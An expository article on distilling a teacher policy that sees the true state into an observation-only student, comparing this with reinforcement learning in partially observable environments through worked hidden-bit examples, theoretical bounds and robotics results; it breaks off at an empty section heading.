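# Copying a teacher that sees the true state into a student that sees only observations: when the decoding error cannot be removed

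## Hidden states, beliefs, teachers and students

Teacher–student distillation trains an agent to act on incomplete or noisy observations. It relies on a simulator, a program that computes the agent's surroundings and therefore holds every fact about them, such as the exact speed of a robot's joints, the friction of the ground, or the position of a car hidden behind a lorry. The developer first trains a teacher, a policy that reads these facts directly. The developer then trains a student to reproduce the teacher's actions using only the camera images and sensor readings available on the real machine, and deploys only the student there.

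Engineers have used the method for walking robots and self-driving cars. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls it expert distillation or teacher-student learning. It is also called "learning by cheating" because the teacher sees the true state, which the student must infer from observations.

Two situations can look identical to the student even though the teacher acts differently in them. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three doors, one of which is correct. The teacher knows which one and walks straight to it. The student's first observation is the same whichever door is correct, so a student trained on recordings of the teacher learns only the average of the teacher's behaviour and picks a door at random. It also does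 not learn to rule out a door after a failed attempt, because the teacher never fails and the recordings therefore contain no failed attempts. Whether more data, more memory or a better way of copying would help depends on the environment, and explaining how requires a model of an environment with a hidden state.

### The decision problem

The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has these parts:

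- The **state** s is everything about the environment that bears on what happens next.
- The **observation** x is what the agent receives. The environment draws it at random from a distribution that depends on the current state, O(x | s), called the emission.
- The **action** a is what the agent does.
- The **transition** P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.
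- The **reward** R(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1.
- The **horizon** H is the number of steps in an episode.

At each step, the environment produces an observation from the state, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The transition is called "Markov" because, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier states. Observations do not have this property. For example, a single camera frame does not show how fast a leg is moving, but two frames may.

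A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and its return, written J, is the expected sum of rewards over an episode. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, scale the rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. A shortfall of 0.1 in return is then a tenth of that maximum, whatever the episode's length.

Dynamics are deterministic if the current state and action determine the next state, and stochastic if the next state is still random given both. These terms describe only the transitions, so an environment with deterministic dynamics may still start in a random state and have a noisy sensor.

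### A hidden bit

One toy environment is small enough to work through by hand. The state is a single bit, 0 or 1, initially set by a fair coin toss. A sensor displays the bit at every step and is wrong with probability q = 0.1, independently each time. The agent names a value, 0 or 1, and earns 1/H if the value equals the bit. It does not see its rewards while it acts, since a reward would reveal the bit.

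The environment comes in three versions:

| Version | What happens to the bit between steps | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | It never changes | Deterministic |
| Flipping | It flips with probability p | Stochastic |
| Redrawn | A new fair coin toss replaces it | Stochastic |

The fixed and redrawn versions are the flipping version with p = 0 and p = 1/2. Raising p from 0 to 1/2 therefore takes the bit from never changing to being independent of its past values at each step. Song and colleagues use the redrawn version in one of their proofs. In all three versions, an agent that saw the bit would name it correctly every time and get a return of exactly 1.

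The hidden-bit problem deliberately gives the agent no way to seek information, because naming a value changes neither the bit nor the sensor. Any failure of copying must therefore come from the noise, not from a student that never learned to explore. In the three-door problem, by contrast, trying a door also tests it.

### The belief and its update

An agent that cannot see the state can maintain a belief, b, which is the probability distribution over the current state given every observation and action so far. The belief contains all the information the history gives about the current state, so the best observation-only policy can choose actions from the belief alone.

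Bayesian filtering updates the belief in two steps. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then receives observation x. It first pushes the belief through the transition, which gives a prediction:

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

It then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state and rescales the results to sum to 1:

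b′(s′) = O(x | s′) · b⁻(s′) / Σ_z O(x | z) · b⁻(z)

Suppose the flipping bit has p = 0.2 and an agent is 90% confident that the bit is 1. After the transition, the bit is 1 if it was 1 and stayed or was 0 and flipped, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the sensor then shows a 1, the weight for "bit is 1" is 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666, and the weight for "bit is 0" is 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026. Dividing 0.666 by the total of 0.692 gives a new belief of about 0.96. If the sensor had shown a 0, the weights would have been 0.074 and 0.234, and the belief in a 1 would have dropped to about 0.24.

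The possible flip lowered the agent's confidence, but the reading of 1 raised it by more. A reading of 0 would have changed the agent's mind.

This calculation describes the state correctly only if the policy that produced the history acts on observations and past actions alone. Song and colleagues prove that the belief is then the true conditional distribution of the state. When somebody who can see the state chooses the actions, as in recordings of a teacher, the actions carry information about the state that the formula above leaves out.

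### Teacher, student and window

A teacher is a policy that chooses its action from the true state, and a student is a policy that chooses from past observations and actions. Papers call the teacher an expert, a latent policy or a privileged policy, and the student an executable policy, because only the student can run outside the simulator. An optimal teacher is the best policy among those that see the true state. Finding it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fully visible state.

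Most students receive only a window of the last L observations, which practitioners call a frame stack, rather than the whole history. An early and influential system for Atari games used the last four frames, and the robot experiments of Song and colleagues use three unless otherwise stated. Their theory also includes the actions taken during the window, but their experiments follow common practice and stack only observations.

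A student that sees only the last L steps can at best start from a general assumption about the state L steps ago and update from there. The belief contraction error is the gap between the belief it reaches and the belief from the full history. This error matters most for reinforcement learning from observations.

### Three ways to copy

Distillation is supervised learning. Each training example pairs a history with the action that the teacher takes in the state behind that history. Training minimizes the average mismatch between the student's action and the teacher's. In *To Distill or Decide?*, a seminar talk with the same title as the paper, Song writes the main methods as a single objective that differs only in the distribution of training histories, which depends on who was acting when the data was collected.

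**Behaviour cloning** trains the student on recordings of the teacher's own episodes, as one would train any classifier. This takes little effort and works even when the developer can no longer query the teacher. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain the main weakness. The student's actions influence what it observes next, so after one mistake it may face observations that never occurred in the recordings, where it has learned nothing useful, and make further mistakes.

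With a hidden state there is a second weakness, known as latching, which the fixed-bit example shows in isolation. The teacher names the bit at every step, so in the recordings each action after the first equals the one before it. A student whose window includes past actions can match the recordings perfectly from the second step on by repeating the previous action, so it has no reason to use the sensor again. When deployed, it bases its first action on one noisy reading and repeats that action to the end of the episode, even when later readings would have revealed a mistake. Past actions were reliable evidence in training because the teacher had seen the bit, but the student's own past actions are only as reliable as the readings it based them on. Song and colleagues leave open whether latching explains any of the weakness of behaviour cloning in their robot experiments.

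**DAgger**, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed in answer to the first weakness. It runs in rounds:

1. The teacher acts for some episodes, and the student trains on them as in behaviour cloning.
2. The student acts. At every state it visits, the algorithm asks the teacher what it would have done and stores the answer next to the student's history.
3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new student trains on the whole set.
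4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the student that does best on validation data.

The student is thus trained on its own mistakes, together with the teacher's corrections. In the general algorithm, the teacher may take some of the actions in the early rounds, when the student still performs poorly. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest form, in which the teacher acts only in the first round, often performed best. DAgger needs a teacher that can answer at any state the student reaches. This is a burden on a human demonstrator but takes almost no extra computation for a policy inside a simulator, which explains much of the method's appeal here. DAgger also weakens latching, because the student's own actions leak nothing about the state. The first round's recordings still contain the leak, but their share of the data shrinks with every round.

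**Forward**, which predates DAgger, trains a separate policy for each time step. It fits the policy for step 1, runs it to find out which histories occur at step 2, fits the policy for step 2 on those, and continues to step H. Each policy therefore trains on the histories it will encounter when deployed. Ross and colleagues judge Forward impractical for most real applications because a thousand-step episode would need a thousand policies, and the procedure can't produce a complete set until it has trained the last one.

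Forward is useful in proofs because one can write down exactly what each policy converges to. Song and colleagues analyse a variant in which the last L actions before each training example are random. Random actions carry no information about the state, so the belief formula holds within the window. Theorems about Forward are only an approximate guide to DAgger, the method people run.

### How much doubt is left

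All three methods ask the student to match an action that depends on the state, so it matters how well the history identifies the state. Song and colleagues measure this by what they call decodability error, or decoding error for short. At step h, under policy π, it is

ε_h(π) = E[1 − maxₛ b_h(s)]

The quantity inside the brackets is the probability that the most likely state is wrong. The expectation E averages it over the histories the policy produces. A decoding error of zero means the history always determines the state.

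For example, in the update above, the agent starts with a 0.10 chance that its best guess is wrong, and the possible flip raises that chance to 0.26. A reading of 1, which has probability 0.692, lowers it to about 0.04, and a reading of 0, with probability 0.308, lowers it to about 0.24. The average over the two readings is 0.10, so here one reading exactly offsets the error added by one possible flip. Over many steps, the outcome depends on the dynamics.

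Decoding error is defined using the exact belief given the full history. For a given policy, a larger network, a longer window or more training data cannot lower it, so any loss that follows from it is irreducible. A neural network that predicts the state poorly does not by itself show that decoding error is high, because its mistakes may come from too little data, a poor fit or a short window, as well as from real ambiguity about the state.

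The theory uses total variation distance to relate uncertainty about states to lost reward. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Here the distributions are over whole episodes, including every state, observation, action and reward from start to finish. Because the total reward in an episode is between 0 and 1, the returns of two policies can differ by no more than the total variation distance between their episode distributions. A large distance does not prove a large loss, because two policies can behave quite differently and have the same return.

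### A sensor that is usually right

How much doubt there is depends on the sensor, and much of the theory assumes a simple one. In the noisy-sensor model the emission at each step is a mixture:

O(x | s) = (1 − δ) · (clean emission) + δ · (arbitrary emission)

A clean observation identifies the state, because no two states can produce the same one. A state can have many clean observations, just as a thousand different images may show the same robot pose, as long as none of them also shows another pose. With probability δ, the observation instead comes from an arbitrary distribution. It may then be a blank frame or a misleading image that belongs to a different state. Song and colleagues call this model a δ-perturbed Block MDP, after the Block MDP, an older model in which every observation is clean.

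The hidden bit fits with δ = 0.1 if the arbitrary emission always shows the wrong value, and with δ = 0.2 if the arbitrary emission is a coin toss that is right half the time. The sensor is wrong 10% of the time in both cases, so δ is an upper bound on its error rate.

In the talk, Song motivates the model with occasional occlusion, such as an arm that sometimes blocks the camera. This example fits the model only loosely, because the model's noise is independent from step to step given the state, whereas an obstacle that blocks the view in one frame will usually block it in the next. A modeller could count the obstacle as part of the state, but then the blocked frames may no longer identify the state, and the sensor is no longer mostly clean. Song and colleagues name the independence of the noise as a limitation of their theory.

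### Two different shortfalls

A student that earns less than its teacher may do so because nobody could do better without seeing the state, or because copying has produced a worse policy than the observations allow. With an optimal teacher the shortfall splits exactly:

J(teacher) − J(student) = [J(teacher) − J(best observation-only policy)] + [J(best observation-only policy) − J(student)]

The first bracket is the **information shortfall**, the performance lost because the student cannot see the state. It is never negative, since a policy that picks the best action for each state separately does at least as well as one that must pick a single action for several states. Every student has this shortfall, however the developer trained it. The second bracket is the **imitation shortfall**, the further performance lost by copying the teacher. It is never negative either, because the distilled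 student is itself an observation-only policy and cannot outperform the best such policy. Reinforcement learning from observations can in principle bring it to zero.

The three-door example has both costs. Suppose the agent has two attempts and earns 1 if either finds the right door. The teacher earns 1. The best observation-only policy tries two different doors and succeeds with probability 2/3. The student cloned from recordings picks at random both times and succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. The information cost is 1/3 and the imitation cost is 1/9, so three quarters of the student's shortfall would remain after perfect training.

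Cai and colleagues prove that the loss from imitation can remain even with unlimited data. They construct environments with one step, two states, two observations and two actions, where γ measures how informative the observations are and γ = 1 means that the observation identifies the state. In these environments, the distilled student falls short of the best observation-only policy by at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4, where ε can be arbitrarily small. A two-valued sensor that is wrong one time in ten has γ = 0.8, so the lower bound on the loss is just under 0.05. The result holds whichever policy collects the data and whichever standard measure of mismatch the training minimises, so switching from behaviour cloning to DAgger does not remove the loss.

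Much of the dispute between the two camps depends on whether they mean the return a student loses by seeing only observations or the further return it loses by imitating the teacher. Song and colleagues prove, for example, that in some noisy-sensor environments with stochastic dynamics, no observation-only policy can closely reproduce the optimal teacher's episodes, however long its window. The theorem also applies to the observation-only policy that reinforcement learning produces, so it does not by itself show that copying is the worse choice. Training two students in the same environment, one by distillation and one by reinforcement learning, comes closer to answering the practical question. Both lose the same return from missing information, so this loss cancels when the distilled student's return is subtracted from the reinforcement learner's. The difference equals the distilled student's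 loss from imitation, minus whatever the reinforcement learner has lost through limited computation or a poor search.

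## The case for training a teacher on the true state and copying it

An agent that learns from camera images by reinforcement learning must work out what the images show and which actions earn reward at the same time, and each task delays the other. The agent cannot learn to walk through doorways until it can tell a doorway from a wall, and it cannot learn from reward that the difference matters until it has walked through a few. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes the two tasks as "learning to see and learning to act" and proposes solving them in turn. The teacher is given the true state, so it learns only to act. The student then learns mainly to see, because the teacher has already worked out what to do in each state.

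The student's learning problem is also easier than reinforcement learning, because the teacher labels every step. If a robot falls over at step 300, a reinforcement learning algorithm receives a low return and must work out which of the 300 actions was at fault. In distillation, the student receives 300 labels, each giving the action the teacher would have taken at that step. These labels are useful even while the student still performs badly, whereas a reinforcement learner that never succeeds may get almost no signal to improve on.

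### From QMDP to walking robots

The idea of starting from a policy that sees the state is older than deep learning. In 1995 it served as a shortcut for planning in a POMDP whose probabilities the planner already knew. The method, QMDP, appears in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* by Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995). It first solves the problem as if the state were visible, which gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. At run time it averages these values over the belief and picks the action with the highest average:

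a = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

With a belief of 0.96 that the hidden bit is 1, QMDP selects 1. This rule is optimal in that environment because the agent's actions affect neither the bit nor the sensor. It can fail in other environments because Q assumes that the state will be visible from the next step onwards, and so assigns no value to gathering information. QMDP also needs the exact belief, which requires a full model of the environment, whereas distillation needs only a simulator.

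Chen and colleagues applied the idea to self-driving cars in the CARLA driving simulator. Their teacher received a bird's-eye map with seven layers, four for road, lane boundaries, vehicles and pedestrians, and three for the colours of traffic lights. Their student received the picture from one forward-facing camera. Both also received the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The map contained more numbers than the picture, about 258,000 against 184,000, so the teacher's advantage came from what the numbers represented. For example, a pedestrian appears as the same mark on the same layer of the map in sunshine and in rain.

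The teacher was itself trained by imitation, on about four hours of driving by a handcrafted autopilot that could read the simulator's internal state. Chen and colleagues admit that it seems odd for two rounds of imitation to be easier than imitating a driver directly from camera images. They give two reasons. The teacher learns faster from the map, which the developers could also shift and rotate to create examples of the car facing the pavement, paired with the correct way back to the road. Unlike a recording, a trained teacher can also label any state the student reaches, which makes DAgger possible, and can provide the action it would take at each moment under all four commands, not just the one in force.

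The student was the first system to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark. On a harder benchmark, NoCrash, it beat the previous best by 18 percentage points in dense traffic. CILRS, the main system it was compared with, also learned by imitation, so these results are good evidence for splitting imitation into two stages, but they do not compare imitation with reinforcement learning.

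*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to such a test. Its four-legged robot walks by sensing only its joints and the motion of its body. In simulation, the teacher also knew the shape of the ground and the robot's contact with it. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), describes how the student learns from the teacher. A network compresses the privileged facts into a short code, and the teacher acts on this code and the robot's own state. The student estimates the code from its sensing history and imitates the teacher's actions.

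Lee and colleagues first tried to train the walking policy directly, by reinforcement learning without the privileged facts. It failed to learn to walk within a reasonable time, which they attributed to a sparse training signal. The distilled student then walked well using only the body sensors, so the sensors must have carried enough information, and the direct training had failed to find a policy that used it. This is about the best single piece of evidence for the view, although it concerns one network and 2020 training budgets. Song and colleagues also cite controlled experiments by Mu and colleagues (2025) in which distillation trained faster and more steadily than reinforcement learning from observations.

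In the field, the student drove two robots through four hour-long missions of an underground robotics competition without a failure. On moss it walked at 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for a conventional controller. Besides the teacher, Lee and colleagues found two other ingredients crucial, a network that reads a long stretch of sensing history and a curriculum that made the simulated terrain harder as the robot improved. When a step 16.8 cm high caught the robot's foot, the student detected this from the history of its body sensors alone and lifted the foot higher than in normal walking, although nobody had programmed that reflex.

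### A robot arm in 2026

Robot builders still use the method. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained an arm to push objects aside until it can grasp a target among them. While the arm pushes, it hides some objects from the camera. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, giving it the position of every object. The student sees only the objects in view, and has a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It also gets a forecast, which the teacher makes before the first push, while the view is clear, by playing through the whole task once in simulation. The student learned first by behaviour cloning and then through three rounds of DAgger.

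| Policy, on 511 simulated test scenes | Success |
|---|---|
| Teacher, seeing every object throughout | 96.7% |
| Student after DAgger | 90.7% |
| The same student without recurrent memory | 85.8% |
| Student trained by behaviour cloning only | 66.7% |
| Replay of the teacher's forecast, with no feedback | 43.4% |

Much of the student's success came from having a teacher that can label any state. With 26,373 labels, the student succeeded 66.7% of the time when the labels were for states the teacher visited, and 87.8% when they were for states the student visited. Quadrupling the number of labels from the teacher's own episodes raised the success rate only from 66.7% to 78.8%.

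Unusually, the teacher could also run outside the simulator, because the real robot's arm could withdraw to restore the view, which it did about 17 times per trial. The teacher succeeded in 95% of 40 trials and took 193 seconds on average. The student succeeded in 90%, two trials fewer, and took 67 seconds. Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not train a student by reinforcement learning on the same observations, so it is unclear how much of the gap to the teacher comes from copying and how much from the blocked view. They also point to VIRAL, a 2026 system for humanoid robots, which uses behaviour cloning and DAgger to copy a policy that sees the full state into one that works from camera images.

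### Why the search can be so expensive without the state

Engineering successes leave open whether the advantage is one of principle. Theory gives a clear answer for environments in which the history reveals the state exactly. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, studied those in which a short window is enough. An environment is **L-step decodable** if some function φ recovers the current state from the last L observations and the actions between them, for every history that can occur:

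s_h = φ_h(x_{h−L+1}, a_{h−L+1}, …, a_{h−1}, x_h)

The function exists, but the learner does not know it. The Block MDP is the case L = 1, and a robot whose camera shows its position but not its speed may need L = 2. The hidden bit is not decodable for any L, because every reading in the window could be wrong.

Even when φ exists, finding a good policy without seeing states can be very slow. Efroni and colleagues prove that in some L-step decodable environments, any algorithm that sees only observations needs on the order of A^L/ε² episodes to guarantee a policy within ε of the best return, where A is the number of actions.

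The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock. The agent starts in a good state. At each step, one action leads to the next good state, and every other action leads to a bad state from which the agent can't recover. The agent earns a reward only if it is still in a good state at the end. The observations are always blank, but the past actions determine the state, so the environment is decodable. However, an agent that doesn't know the combination learns from a failed attempt only that this one sequence was wrong.

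With A = 4 and L = 10, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences to try. If the reward is noisy and the learner must come within ε = 0.1 of the best return, the bound grows by a factor of 100, to roughly 100 million episodes, up to a constant.

A teacher in the same lock sees which state each action leads to. There are at most two states at each of the ten steps, so it can try every action in every state within 2 × 4 × 10 = 80 episodes. This reveals the combination, which the student can then learn from one recording. The student doesn't need to learn how to interpret its observations in this example, so the entire saving comes from the teacher's search.

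Few real tasks resemble this lock. Robots usually receive informative images, and developers usually design rewards that arrive before the task is finished. The number of sequences also falls quickly as the window shrinks, to only 64 for L = 3. Efroni and colleagues give an algorithm that needs a number of samples proportional to A^L times a polynomial in the remaining quantities, so reinforcement learning from observations is feasible in principle when a short window suffices. The theoretical case for a teacher is strongest when the agent must remember many steps back.

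### A guarantee for copying

Cai and colleagues prove that access to the state removes the exponential cost, under what they call the **deterministic filter condition**. The first observation must identify the starting state. After that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together fix the new state:

s_h = ψ_h(s_{h−1}, a_{h−1}, x_h)

This is equivalent to the full history always determining the current state. It is weaker than L-step decodability, because the information that identifies the state may come from any number of steps back.

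The name is a little misleading, since the dynamics may be random. If a robot takes a lift that stops at one of two floors at random, the condition holds as long as the view from the door tells the floors apart. Each observation doesn't have to identify the state by itself. Two floors may look identical if the robot knows which floor it came from and how far it travelled. The condition fails when the lift stops at random and opens onto identical corridors, because the robot can't tell which floor it is on. It also fails for the fixed hidden bit, even though the dynamics are deterministic, because the bit's initial value is random and the first reading may be wrong.

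When the condition holds, Cai and colleagues build a student as follows:

1. Train a teacher with any standard algorithm for visible states.
2. Run the teacher in the simulator. At each step, record the previous state, the action, the new observation and the new state.
3. Store these records as a table, the decoder, which returns the new state when given the other three.
4. Deploy the student without access to the state. It looks up the first state from the first observation, then feeds each decoded state back into the table to decode the next. At every step it takes the action that the teacher would take in the decoded state.

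Because the new state is unique, one example is enough to fill an entry correctly, so the decoder can fail only when it meets a combination missing from the recordings. With 4 actions, 100 states and 100 observations, the table for one step has 40,000 entries, but combinations that the teacher rarely meets matter little. Let ε now stand for the probability of a decoding mistake anywhere in an episode. Cai and colleagues prove that the number of episodes and the computing time needed to reach a given ε grow only polynomially with the horizon, the numbers of states, actions and observations, and 1/ε. Neither depends on the window length L, which the developer does not need to know.

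They then bound what the mistakes cost. As long as every decoded state has been right, the student acts exactly as the teacher would and earns the same rewards. This is why recordings of the teacher are enough, without DAgger: the student cannot stray from the teacher's path before its first decoding mistake. The proof takes the worst case for the remaining episodes, in which the student earns nothing and the teacher would have earned the maximum. Cai and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so the maximum is H, and

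J(student) ≥ J(teacher) − Hε

For an episode of 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, the student loses at most 1 out of a possible reward of 1,000. Song and colleagues scale rewards so that a whole episode is worth at most 1, which makes the loss at most ε. If the teacher is optimal, the student is also this close to the best observation-only policy, since no observation-only policy can beat the teacher.

A table doesn't work for camera images, because they almost never repeat. For large observation spaces, Cai and colleagues replace it with a classifier trained to identify the new state. The number of episodes needed then depends on how complex the classifier must be, not on how many different images exist. This separates seeing, which becomes a classification problem, from acting, which follows the teacher.

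Practical systems seldom make the split so cleanly. Boyalakuntla and colleagues train their student to match the teacher's action probabilities, without training it to reconstruct the hidden objects. Lee and colleagues train theirs to estimate a compressed code for the terrain. The guarantee therefore covers a method similar, but not identical, to the one engineers use. Cai and colleagues tested their version only in tiny random environments with two or three states.

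### What the argument assumes

The guarantee holds only if the history determines the state and the simulator reports the state exactly. Cai and colleagues leave open what happens when the state information is biased, incomplete or delayed. Song and colleagues doubt that the history determines the state in their image-based walking tasks, because networks trained to predict the state kept making errors, especially early in an episode, though they note that a poor fit could also explain such errors.

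Copying can succeed even when the student can't recover the full state, because the student only has to reproduce the teacher's action, and the history may determine that action while leaving parts of the state unknown. Suppose a car is approaching a parked lorry that may hide a pedestrian. If the teacher slows down for every parked lorry, the student can copy it perfectly without knowing whether anyone is there. If the teacher can see behind the lorry and brakes only when there is a pedestrian, the student has the same problem as in the three-door example.

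## The case for reinforcement learning from observations

A developer trains a distilled student to match the teacher's actions but judges it by its reward. These two standards can conflict whenever the teacher acts on facts that the student can't recover. Reinforcement learning from observations trains the student on reward alone. The algorithm tries policies that take past observations and actions as input, measures the reward they earn, and shifts towards those that earn more. The student can carry out every policy in this search, so training never pushes it towards an action that depends on seeing behind the parked lorry. It may even learn an action the teacher never takes. A driver who can see behind the lorry either stops or drives on at full speed, but the best choice for a driver who can't may be to creep past.

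With the redrawn bit, for example, the algorithm learns from its training rewards to name whatever the sensor shows, which is correct nine times in ten. Its return is 0.9, the best any observation-only policy can achieve. Song and colleagues point out that constant redrawing makes the problem easy for reinforcement learning, because the episode splits into H separate one-step problems. The student still has an information cost of 0.1, the return it loses by not seeing the bit, but its imitation cost is zero. Training on rewards also encourages useful information-gathering, such as trying a second door when the first was wrong.

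All this concerns what reinforcement learning could find, but the search can be hopeless, as in the combination lock of Efroni and colleagues, where every observation is blank. The theoretical case for reinforcement learning from observations, however, concerns environments where each observation carries some information about the state.

### Why a short window can suffice

With two possible observations and two actions, an agent could have any of about a trillion histories after 20 steps, and a policy must specify an action for each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning (computing the best policy for a known model) is intractable in the worst case. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi noticed that the hard environments in one such proof give the agent no observations of the hidden state. They asked whether planning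 becomes easier when observations are informative.

A window of three steps in the same two-by-two environment has only 4³ = 64 possible values. Dropping the older history costs nothing if the belief stays the same without it. The belief contraction error measures how much the belief changes:

c_h(π, L) = E[ Σₛ |b_h(s) − b̂_h(s)| ]

Here b_h is the belief from the full history under policy π, and b̂_h is the belief of an agent that assumes every state was equally likely L steps ago and then updates on the last L observations and actions. The sum is twice the total variation distance between the two, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

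In the version of the example where the hidden bit is redrawn at every step, this error is exactly zero with a window of one, because older readings concern bits that no longer exist. The decoding error is still 0.1 at every step. A short window can therefore contain all the information the history holds about the current state and still leave that state uncertain.

The fixed bit shows the opposite pattern. A long history makes the agent almost certain of the bit, while a window of one reading leaves it 90% confident at best, with a belief contraction error of about 0.36. With three readings, the error falls to about 0.10. All three are right 73% of the time, which gives a belief of 99.9% in the true value. Exactly two are right 24% of the time, which gives a belief of 90%. Most of the remaining error comes from windows with one or two wrong readings.

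When the decoding error is small, the probability of the next observation depends almost entirely on the window and the next action. The window then behaves nearly like a visible state, so an algorithm designed for visible states can treat it as one. This is the theoretical justification for frame stacking.

### Observations that carry information

Each new observation must carry enough information to make up for what the agent forgets. Even-Dar and colleagues introduced a condition for this in 2007, and Golowich and colleagues call it γ-observability. Let O(x | b) be the probability of observation x when the state follows the distribution b. An environment is γ-observable if, at every step and for every pair of distributions b and b′ over states,

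Σₓ |O(x | b) − O(x | b′)| ≥ γ · Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

Two different beliefs about the state must therefore predict visibly different observations. A sensor that is wrong with probability q on a single bit has γ = 1 − 2q, which is 0.8 for q = 0.1. A blank sensor has γ = 0. If the combination lock had a sensor that always showed the state, γ would be 1, and the learner would see what the teacher sees and could find the combination within 80 episodes.

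The condition applies to mixtures of states as well as single states. Suppose state 1 shows a or b at random, state 2 shows c or d, state 3 shows a or c, and state 4 shows b or d. Any two of these states produce different distributions of observations, but an even mixture of states 1 and 2 produces the same distribution as an even mixture of states 3 and 4, so γ = 0. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard when single states differ but mixtures do not.

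Under γ-observability, the belief contraction error provably shrinks exponentially with the window length, whatever the dynamics. Equally strong earlier results for such environments assumed that the dynamics mix the states under every action. A developer can often improve a sensor but can seldom change the dynamics, so a condition on the sensor alone is more useful.

A planner can then work with windows in place of histories. For O observations, A actions and S states, it finds a policy within ε of the best in time

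H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

where C is a constant. The exponent is proportional to the window length, which grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Computer scientists call such a running time quasipolynomial: it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Golowich and colleagues also show that no planner can do much better, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

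γ-observability has one awkward consequence for robotics. It applies to each observation separately. Two states in which a robot has the same pose but different speeds may produce the same camera frame, and then γ = 0. Engineers stack frames partly to recover speed, so the condition fails in one of the cases where they most want a window. The noisy-sensor model has the same restriction, because a clean observation must identify the whole state. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a version of the condition that spans several steps would give similar guarantees.

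### A sharper bound for a sensor that is usually right

The exponential rate hides a very large constant. An environment in the noisy-sensor model has γ of at least 1 − 2δ when δ is below 1/2. Song and colleagues quote the 2023 version of the bound by Golowich and colleagues as

(1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰)^L · O(S)

Since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, each added frame lowers the bound by at most one part in a trillion. With 100 states and δ = 0.01, reducing the bound to 0.01 would take a window of roughly ten trillion steps. A nearly perfect sensor hardly helps, because γ is already close to its maximum of 1.

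Song and colleagues prove a bound that does improve as the sensor gets better. In the noisy-sensor model, under any dynamics,

c_h(π, L) ≤ 2√S · (8δ)^(L/2)

Each extra frame multiplies the bound by √(8δ). For S = 100 and δ = 0.01, this factor is about 0.28, and the bound is 0.45 for L = 3 and 0.01 for L = 6. For δ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.89, so the bound stays above 2, the largest value the error can take, until L = 21, and does not fall to 0.01 until L = 69. When δ is 1/8 or more, longer windows don't improve the bound.

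These figures are upper limits, and the real error can be far smaller. For the fixed bit with δ = 0.1 and L = 3, the formula gives just over 2, while the error worked out above is about 0.10.

### How the proof works

The proof follows two agents who receive the same observations but start from different beliefs, one true and one mistaken. Not every observation brings their beliefs much closer in total variation distance, as Song and colleagues show with a single-bit counterexample.

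Suppose that the bit is 0 and the first agent knows it, while the second gives 0 a probability of only δ², which is 1% when δ = 0.1. One correct reading raises the second agent's probability to only about 8%, so the distance between the two agents is still 0.92. A second correct reading would raise the probability to 45% and a third to 88%. The first reading was therefore useful, even though it reduced the distance by only about 0.07.

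The largest density ratio does register it. This is the largest factor by which the first agent's probability for a state exceeds the second agent's. It starts at 1/0.01 = 100 and drops to 12 after a correct reading. Song and colleagues therefore multiply the distance by the ratio and take the square root of the product. In the example, one reading has these effects:

| Measure of the gap | Before | After a correct reading (90%) | After a wrong reading (10%) | Average after |
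|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.990 | 0.917 | 0.999 | 0.925 |
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 12 | 892 | 100 |
| Product of the two | 99 | 11 | 891 | 99 |
| Square root of the product | 9.95 | 3.32 | 29.85 | 5.97 |

The average of the product doesn't change, because the rare wrong reading increases it so much. Taking the square root reduces that effect, and the average of the square root falls by 40%. Song and colleagues prove that in the noisy-sensor model, an observation always multiplies this average by at most √(8δ). The δ appears because a clean observation rules out every state but one, so the other states keep some probability only through the arbitrary emissions, which have weight δ.

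Between observations, the environment changes state, and both agents update their beliefs using the same transition probabilities. However random the transition is, this update can't increase the distance between their beliefs or the ratio, though it may make both agents less sure of the state.

An agent that starts by treating all S states as equally likely has a ratio of at most S and a distance of at most 1, so the square root of their product starts at √S or less. After L observations, the average of this square root is at most √S · (8δ)^(L/2). The distance never exceeds the square root, and the belief contraction error is twice the distance, which gives the bound.

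### From a good window to a learned policy

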